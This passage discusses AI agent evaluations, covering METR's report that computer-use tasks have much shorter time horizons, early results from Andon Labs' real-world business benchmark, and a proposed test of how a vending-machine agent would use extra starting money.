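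The type of task can matter more than the model. METR's January note reports that time horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen. Poor vision was one reason, so a model may plan a long project well and still fail because it cannot find the right button.

Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think of their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In early results, eight of these businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programs, made 11 sales and lost a total of $1,142. Unlike agents running a simulated vending machine, which start with a product people want and a place to sell it, these agents had to find both. Most never had an early gain to reinvest.

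Final balances also don't show what an agent would do with a lead. Andon Labs could test this by starting some runs with $1,000 instead of $500. If the extra $500 grew over the year, the model would be reinvesting its lead. If the difference stayed near $500, the model would be leaving the money unused, and if it disappeared, the model would be wasting it. With only one machine, even a good model might be unable to grow the extra money, so the test would work better with a business that can expand.
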